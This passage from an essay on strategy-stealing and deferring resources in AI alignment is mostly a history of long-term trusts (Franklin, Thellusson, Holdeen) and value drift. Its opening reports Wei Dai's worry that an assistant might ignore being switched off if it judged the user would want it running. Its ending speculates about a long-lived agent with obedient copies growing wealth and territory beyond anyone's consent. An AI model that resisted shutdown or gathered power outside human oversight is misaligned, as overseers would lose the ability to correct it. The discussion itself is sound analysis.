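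That answer makes the assistant more competitive but harder to control. Wei Dai pointed out that an assistant that serves its user's considered wishes might ignore an attempt to switch it off if it thought the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that this depends on what people's considered wishes are, and said it may be worth making assistants accept correction in every case, to be safe, but the two did not settle the matter. An assistant could collect money and computing power without much guidance, since nearly every plan needs them. But the more a contest depends on surprising moves that only make sense decades later, the more the user has to trust the assistant's judgment.

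### When one system serves some goals better than others

In *Operationalizing Compatibility with Strategy-Stealing*, Evan Hubinger (2020) applied the question to a single system. He asked whether, if a company can train an AI to pursue any goal it names, the AI would be equally good at pursuing all of them.

To compare goals of different difficulty, he measures how much better the AI does than random choice. If the AI does as well as someone who picks at random from the best fraction q of all possible actions, it has −log₂ q bits of optimisation power. An AI that matches the best thousandth has about 10 bits, and one that matches the best millionth has about 20. The training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the number of bits varies little from goal to goal.

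Hubinger's example is an AI that does whatever Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, tells it to. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in good shape. Profit is easy to measure, so the AI might have 20 bits of power when pursuing profit and only 5 when trying to improve the world. Pichai might give it more and more resources because it earns so much, or might have to because competitors do the same. His other values would then lose out even though the AI never disobeyed him.

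This is a problem for deferral, because making money is an accumulation goal and improving the world is usually a spending goal. If the gardeners' machines are excellent at seizing islands but poor at designing gardens, the gardeners could win the contest and be unable to do much with what they won. They might be able to spend some of their wealth on better garden designers, but only if they can tell a good garden from a bad one.

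### What agreements can cure

When a loss would hurt every side in a competition, all of them have a reason to prevent it, and an agreement can do so. Losses that hurt one side and help another remain even when everyone bargains well.

Suppose two powers each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one. Each can burn some of what it owns to claim territory faster, and its share of the new galaxy equals its share of the total burned. Each then does best by burning half of what it has. They split the new galaxy equally, as they would have if neither had burned anything, but each has wasted a quarter of a galaxy. Both would be better off if they agreed to burn nothing.

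Now suppose one of the two powers is made up of machines and can use a fuel that works twice as well but would poison the other power's people. When both choose their best plans, each burns 0.22 galaxies, and the machines win two-thirds of the new galaxy. The table shows how many galaxies each side ends up with. The last two columns assume that they agree to burn nothing and share the savings equally, following the Nash bargaining solution.

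| Situation | People after a race | Machines after a race | People after a deal | Machines after a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fuel | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Machines have the better fuel | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.17 |

The deal saves all the resources that the race would have burned, but it leaves the machines exactly as far ahead as they would have been after racing. The machines don't have to race to get that lead, because the people know what would happen if the talks failed. Better treaties would therefore prevent a great deal of waste without making the strategy-stealing assumption true. Some rivals, such as locusts, would refuse even this deal because they like burning resources.

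Some asymmetries favor the gardeners, because actual rivals have weaknesses too. They may have taboos, need factories that are easy to bomb, or want something so specific that ordinary wealth hardly helps them get it. The gardeners need to know whether the rivals they are likely to meet have advantages that outweigh these weaknesses.

### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

A majority could also stop a minority from making moves that the majority can't copy, as Christiano suggests for unscrupulous rivals. For example, it could take away the sect's weapon before the sect finishes building it. This is probably the majority's best answer to threats and recklessness, provided it finds out in time, because superior numbers can't stop a group that has hidden its weapon until it is ready to fire.

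The drawback, as with stopping locusts, is intrusive control over other people. To be safe from every dangerous rival, the majority might have to limit weapons, population growth, new technology and space travel. It would have to guess which small groups will become dangerous, watch them all, and make sure its own officials don't start competing in the same way. Even if the system did not become a tyranny, it might, like an old guild, grow incompetent and use its power to keep out newcomers. A society that had stopped all competition at home could also be unprepared for aliens that still compete.

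As a rough calculation, suppose that leaving rivals alone would lose a fifth of the future's value on average, as in the earlier locust example. Suppose also that a system of control would prevent this loss but might become a permanent tyranny that destroys all of the future's value. Control is then worth having only if the chance of tyranny is below one in five. If uncontrolled competition would lose only a twentieth, the chance must be below one in twenty.

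The risk also depends on which move the majority wants to stop. Weapons and dangerous experiments need materials and buildings that inspectors can look for, and nearly everyone has a reason to want the inspections. Preventing rivals from exploiting simple goals is harder, because any group of friends with a shared aim does the same thing on a small scale. To stop a movement whose only advantage is that its doctrine is easy to believe, the majority would have to control what people say to one another.

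## Checking the record of those who saved first and meant to spend later

Over the past two centuries, several rich people left money to grow for generations before anyone could spend all of it. These funds are the closest thing to a real test of deferral. Although they were far less dangerous than a sect with a bomb, others interfered with most of the best-known ones, and lawmakers and judges stopped some of them.

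### Franklin's two hundred years

The French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour wrote a parody in which Benjamin Franklin, the American printer and statesman, favoured investing money for centuries to pay for utopian projects. Franklin liked the idea, and in 1789 he changed his will to leave £1,000 each to Boston, his birthplace, and Philadelphia, where he had made his fortune.

In *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1960), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts set out the terms of Franklin's bequest. Each city had to lend the money at 5 per cent, in amounts of £15 to £60, to married craftsmen under 25 who had finished an apprenticeship. Franklin calculated that the interest would turn £1,000 into £131,000 in 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the other £31,000 for another century, growing it to £4,061,000. The city and its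 state would share that sum and could spend it as they liked.

By January 1894, Boston's fund had grown by 4.5 per cent a year to about $431,000, roughly three-quarters of Franklin's forecast. Philadelphia's fund had reached only 18 per cent of its forecast by 1890, according to *The True Legacy of Ben Franklin's Last Will and Testament* (Carosa, 2017). When the second century ended, Boston had $4.5 million and Philadelphia $2 million, according to *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990). *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) puts Franklin's combined forecast for the two funds at $36 million.

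Small differences in annual growth are enough to explain these large shortfalls. If both cities paid out the same fraction after the first century, Boston's fund grew about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than Franklin expected, and Philadelphia's about 1.1 points.

The historian Whitfield Bell told Butterfield that Boston had invested more wisely. Boston had also largely stopped lending to craftsmen. Borrowers struggled to find guarantors, apprenticeships were dying out, and from 1827 the managers kept most of the money with an insurance company. By 1836 less than 6 per cent of the fund was out on loan, and the last loan to a craftsman was in 1886. PineStraw's *Follow the Money*, a review of a book about the bequests, notes that Franklin had not allowed for any defaults, but many later borrowers defaulted or paid late. Carosa puts more of the blame on politicians, who took control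 of Philadelphia's fund much earlier than Boston's.

Franklin wanted to help young craftsmen throughout the 200 years (a process value) and to leave a large sum at the end. Boston protected that sum partly by neglecting the craftsmen.

The Boston fund's growth later slowed too. It rose from $1.58 million in 1959 to $4.5 million in 1990, but American prices rose about four and a half times, so the fund lost around a third of its purchasing power. It did some good in those years by lending money to more than 7,000 medical students, according to Mental Floss. Carosa compares it with a private fund with few investment restrictions, which the industrialist Jacob Schoellkopf set up for Buffalo in 1928. During the 1950s Schoellkopf's fund grew by 285 per cent and Boston's by 75 per cent.

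People fought over Franklin's money whenever a payment came due. In *Franklin's Estate*, a case before the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, his heirs tried to recover Philadelphia's fund by arguing that the bequest was void. According to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, another suit by the heirs delayed Boston's first payment, and the city then spent years arguing over who the rightful managers were. The trade school that Boston built with the money opened in 1908, 17 years late.

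In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature tried to end the trust early and give everything to this school. The state's highest court refused, because Franklin had also meant to make a gift to later generations. In 1993 the same court awarded nearly $5 million to the city and state. The school's president told Nealon (1993), a Boston Globe reporter, that the school had been waiting 34 years for the money. The legislature then passed a law that gave it to the school.

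Philadelphia first planned to spend its share on a concert with Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, a committee recommended grants for school leavers who wanted to learn a trade. The Franklin Institute says in *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story* that it received $850,000, which helped pay for an IMAX cinema and other additions to its science museum.

Franklin did well by the standards of such schemes. The money reached the right cities within a few years of the planned date, and much of it went towards training people for skilled work. But his wishes were easy to satisfy because he had left the final use open. A founder with an unusual aim could not expect politicians two centuries later to choose it without instructions.

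### Thellusson's will and the law against it

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant and director of the Bank of England, died in 1797 with a fortune of about £600,000. He left most of it to grow until every heir then living had died, when it would pass to more distant descendants. A Lapham's Quarterly essay, reposted in *Tips For Growing Your Dynastic Wealth* (2022), says those descendants stood to receive more than £19 million. At 5 per cent, £600,000 would take about 71 years to reach that sum.

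Parliament passed the Accumulations Act in July 1800, three years after Thellusson's death. It limited such saving to a few short periods, like an heir's childhood or the 21 years after the owner's death. At 5 per cent, the fortune would have grown by only about 16 per cent in those three years, so Parliament was responding to the fund's forecast size rather than its actual size.

The Act did not apply to wills already in force, and the courts upheld Thellusson's, but his plan still failed. According to Hansard, Sir James Scarlett told the House of Commons in 1833 that the trustees' surplus savings came to less than £25,000 and that the family had fallen into poverty. The last of the heirs whose lifetimes set the length of the trust died in 1856, and the next generation went to court over who should inherit. According to the reference article *Thellusson v Woodford*, they received little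 more than Thellusson had left, because expenses were so heavy.

At 5 per cent, the money should have grown to nearly £11 million after 59 years. Lawyers may not have caused the whole loss. A research report by English Heritage lists land that the trustees bought between 1804 and 1818, mostly during the Napoleonic Wars, when high food prices made land expensive.

### Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

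Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer and businessman, wanted governments to live on the income from huge endowments instead of taxes. In 1936, to show that this could work, he began setting up trusts that would grow for 500 or 1,000 years and then go to the state of Pennsylvania. He pointed out that one cent invested at 4 per cent becomes a thousand trillion dollars in 1,000 years. In *Holdeen v. Ratterree* (1959), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit was as puzzled as the trial judge about how two such trusts could succeed "when there is only one world".

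Some of the trusts moved gradually from saving to spending. In one 500-year trust, the trustees had to give a Unitarian association one five-hundredth of the income in the first year, two five-hundredths in the second, and so on. With an income of 5 per cent a year, that trust would have grown about 200,000-fold by the end, compared with about 39 billion-fold if the trustees had saved all the income.

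While Holdeen was still alive, the tax authorities demanded about $2 million in extra income tax from him and his wife for 1951 to 1957, arguing that he still controlled the money in the trusts. In *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* (1975), the United States Tax Court counted about 186 trust agreements and 92 cases pending in 1970. The court rejected most of the tax claims for 1951 to 1957, but Holdeen had died in 1967.

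Holdeen's attempts to preserve his goals made some of these disputes worse. He had kept the right to change the beneficiaries of several trusts, and the appeals court described the trustees as "virtually pawns in his financial chess game". The court therefore allowed the government to tax him on the 1945 income of those trusts, but not on the income of the one trust in which he had reserved no powers.

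In *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled that the instructions to save for centuries had been void from the start. It relied on its 1964 decision about a man who had left money to grow for 400 years for the benefit of Masonic homes. According to the 1964 opinion, the Masons had asked for the income every year instead, and the state supported them. Even the people a fund is meant to help may want to end it early, since they will not be alive to receive the final payment.

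One estimate put the value of Holdeen's trusts at over $12 million. He foresaw that judges might object, so he directed that any income the trustees could not lawfully save should go to the Unitarians, and the court gave it to them.

### Why others don't leave a hoard alone

In the economic models behind Ramsey's conjecture, the most patient family can end up owning all the capital while no one else intervenes. Real people can intervene by voting, suing and collecting taxes. Their reasons are partly selfish, because heirs and charities want money now, but they may also fear what the owners of a very large fortune could do to everyone else. In *Hillyard v. Miller*, an 1849 decision of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, the chief justice quoted an English judge's warning that letting families tie up their estates for ever would be "destructive of the commonwealth".

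Milder measures also compound. *Whelan Estate* concerned a charity that would have had to wait 30 to 40 years for a bequest to reach $100,000. One argument for paying out sooner was that the United States had introduced a 4 per cent tax on the investment income of private foundations in 1969. Such a tax lowers the annual return of a fund earning 5 per cent by 0.2 percentage points, which would leave the fund with 37 per cent of its untaxed value after 500 years. American law also requires most private foundations to spend about 5 per cent of their assets each year, so few of them can grow quickly.

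A simple growth model ignores that a larger fund may be more likely to provoke a response, such as confiscation. Suppose a fund grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the economy, and its yearly chance of confiscation equals its share of national wealth. Once it owns 2 per cent of that wealth, the risk cancels the extra growth. After that, further saving reduces the share the fund can expect to have.

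Some changes in the law have favored long trusts. *From Here to Eternity* (2011) describes how trusts lasting 1,000 years or forever became fashionable among wealthy Americans after a 1986 tax law made them attractive. Some trusts that stayed within the older limits also paid out as planned. The Michigan lumber baron Wellington Burt, who died in 1919, made his family wait until 21 years after the death of the last grandchild who was alive when he died. His descendants received around $100 million in 2011, though readers of *Remote Descendants and the Real Beneficiaries of Long-Term Trusts* (2011) argued over whether the trustees should have earned much more.

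### Foundations that outlived their founders

A foundation can lose its original purpose even if it keeps its money. Edsel Ford set up the Ford Foundation in 1936 with $25,000, and gifts of shares in the family's car company later made it the largest in the world. His son Henry Ford II resigned from its board four decades after it was founded, complaining in his letter that the foundation owed its existence to capitalism but its work barely reflected this.

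It is hard to say whether the foundation betrayed its founders, because its charter mentioned only scientific, educational and charitable purposes for the public welfare, and the trustees kept to those. Like Franklin, the Fords had left later generations a lot of freedom, but a member of the Ford family disliked how the trustees used it.

Strict instructions can fail too. Senator Augustus Bacon left land called Baconsfield to the city of Macon, Georgia, as a park for white people. When the courts ruled that the park could not exclude black people, the land went back to his heirs, and according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy it is now an office park. The Chronicle also describes the trust that the chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife set up for an orphanage for poor white boys. The trust's managers had to change the admission rules as attitudes to race, sex and orphanages changed.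 Few people today would want to restore either founder's original terms, so changes that a founder would consider value drift can be moral progress in the eyes of everyone else.

The retail magnate Julius Rosenwald, who paid for thousands of schools for black children in the American South, thought that foundations should spend all their money within a generation. In a 1929 essay quoted in Philanthropy Daily, he argued that ageing trustees care more about conserving funds than using them well. His own fund closed in 1948, 16 years after his death.

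Suppose a foundation has $100 million and earns 5 per cent a year above inflation. It can spend $5 million a year forever, or about $7.1 million a year for 25 years. If money does no good once the foundation has lost its purpose, the permanent foundation can expect to do more for that purpose as long as the yearly chance of losing it is below about 5 per cent. A founder who shares Rosenwald's view of trustees might reasonably think that chance is higher.

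### What a patient donor has to earn

The economist Philip Trammell has studied this choice more generally. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, allows the interest rate, the cost of doing good and the donor's discount rate to change over time, and considers how other donors will respond. If everything stays constant and there are no other donors, a simple version of the rule is that waiting does more good when

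r − x − v > b.

Here r is the fund's yearly return after fees and taxes, x is the yearly chance that someone confiscates the fund, and v is the yearly chance that value drift diverts it to other purposes. The last term, b, is the rate at which the benefits of a gift made today would grow, for instance because the recipients invest it.

After T years, saving does on average e^((r − x − v − b)T) times as much good as giving at the start. The table shows this ratio for four invented funds.

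| Fund | r | x | v | b | Good done after 100 years, compared with giving now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and loyal | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 7.4 times |
| Trustees less loyal | 5% | 0.5% | 3% | 2% | 0.61 times |
| Recipients invest as well as the fund | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.37 times |
| Costs take most of the return, as with Thellusson | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2% | 0.14 times |

As with the famine-relief fund, the average outcome can be high when failure is likely. Even the first fund has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting the century with its money and purpose intact.

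Sceptics of patient giving often note that many Islamic charitable endowments meant to be permanent have disappeared. Defenders reply that these losses weren't independent, because a single conquest could end many endowments at once. An endowment with a 0.5 per cent risk of being lost each year has a 0.7 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If a donor divides the money between ten countries with separate risks, the chance that at least one part survives is about 6.5 per cent. Splitting the money doesn't change the average amount that survives, so it helps a donor with an aim that needs only a limited sum much more than one who values every pound equally.

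Other donors can also take advantage of a patient one. Trammell found that impatient funders gain by moving first, since they can leave the later bills to the patient fund.

### People who promised and stopped

The least certain number in the formula is v. Joey Savoie, who helps to start charities, looked for evidence among people he knew in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money or careers. In *Empirical data on value drift* (2018), he found that roughly half of 38 people who had been involved five years earlier had since dropped out.

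If that rate continued, it would amount to about 13 per cent a year, more than almost any investment earns. But the least committed people probably leave first, so the rate should fall over time. The sample is also tiny and relies on one person's judgments of their own acquaintances. Some of those who left may still give money without telling anyone in the movement.

Another source is the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), a report by the Institute for Policy Studies, found that only eight of the 22 American signatories who had died had kept the promise. The sample is again small, some estates take years to settle, and the institute campaigns for higher taxes on the rich. The report also counts gifts to family foundations toward the pledge, though the foundations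 may not spend the money for decades.

The report found that 32 of the first 57 American signatories were still billionaires and had become much richer since 2010. They may have lost interest in giving, or they may have been deferring it as the gardeners do.

People who expect to become less generous can give up control of their money early. In the United States, they can put it into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they can recommend grants but can't take anything back. This prevents them from later spending the money on themselves, but not from changing their minds about which charities deserve support.

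### Savers who do not die

Future agents might avoid some of these failures. Franklin was dead by the time Boston stopped lending to craftsmen, so he could not object or suggest whom to help once apprenticeships had disappeared. An agent that lived for 200 years could have done both. If its copies kept its goals, it could also have appointed them as trustees, and would have had less reason to share Rosenwald's worry about trustees.

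Neither ability would have protected it from everyone else. Holdeen was alive for the first decade of his tax disputes, and Parliament acted against funds like Thellusson's when his had hardly begun to grow. Loyal copies might even add to the risk. The courts taxed Holdeen on some of his trusts because the trustees did what he wanted, and they might likewise treat a thousand obedient copies as one very rich owner.

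The historical record also can't show how often deferral succeeds. There are only a few famous cases, and people remember strange wills and spectacular lawsuits better than funds that quietly paid out on time.

All these savers held their wealth as investments, land titles and legal claims, which had value only while courts and governments recognised them. An agent that could defend its own territory would depend much less on anyone's consent. But it would probably have to grow for a long time first, among people who could still stop it and who would have better reasons to be afraid than Parliament had in 1800.
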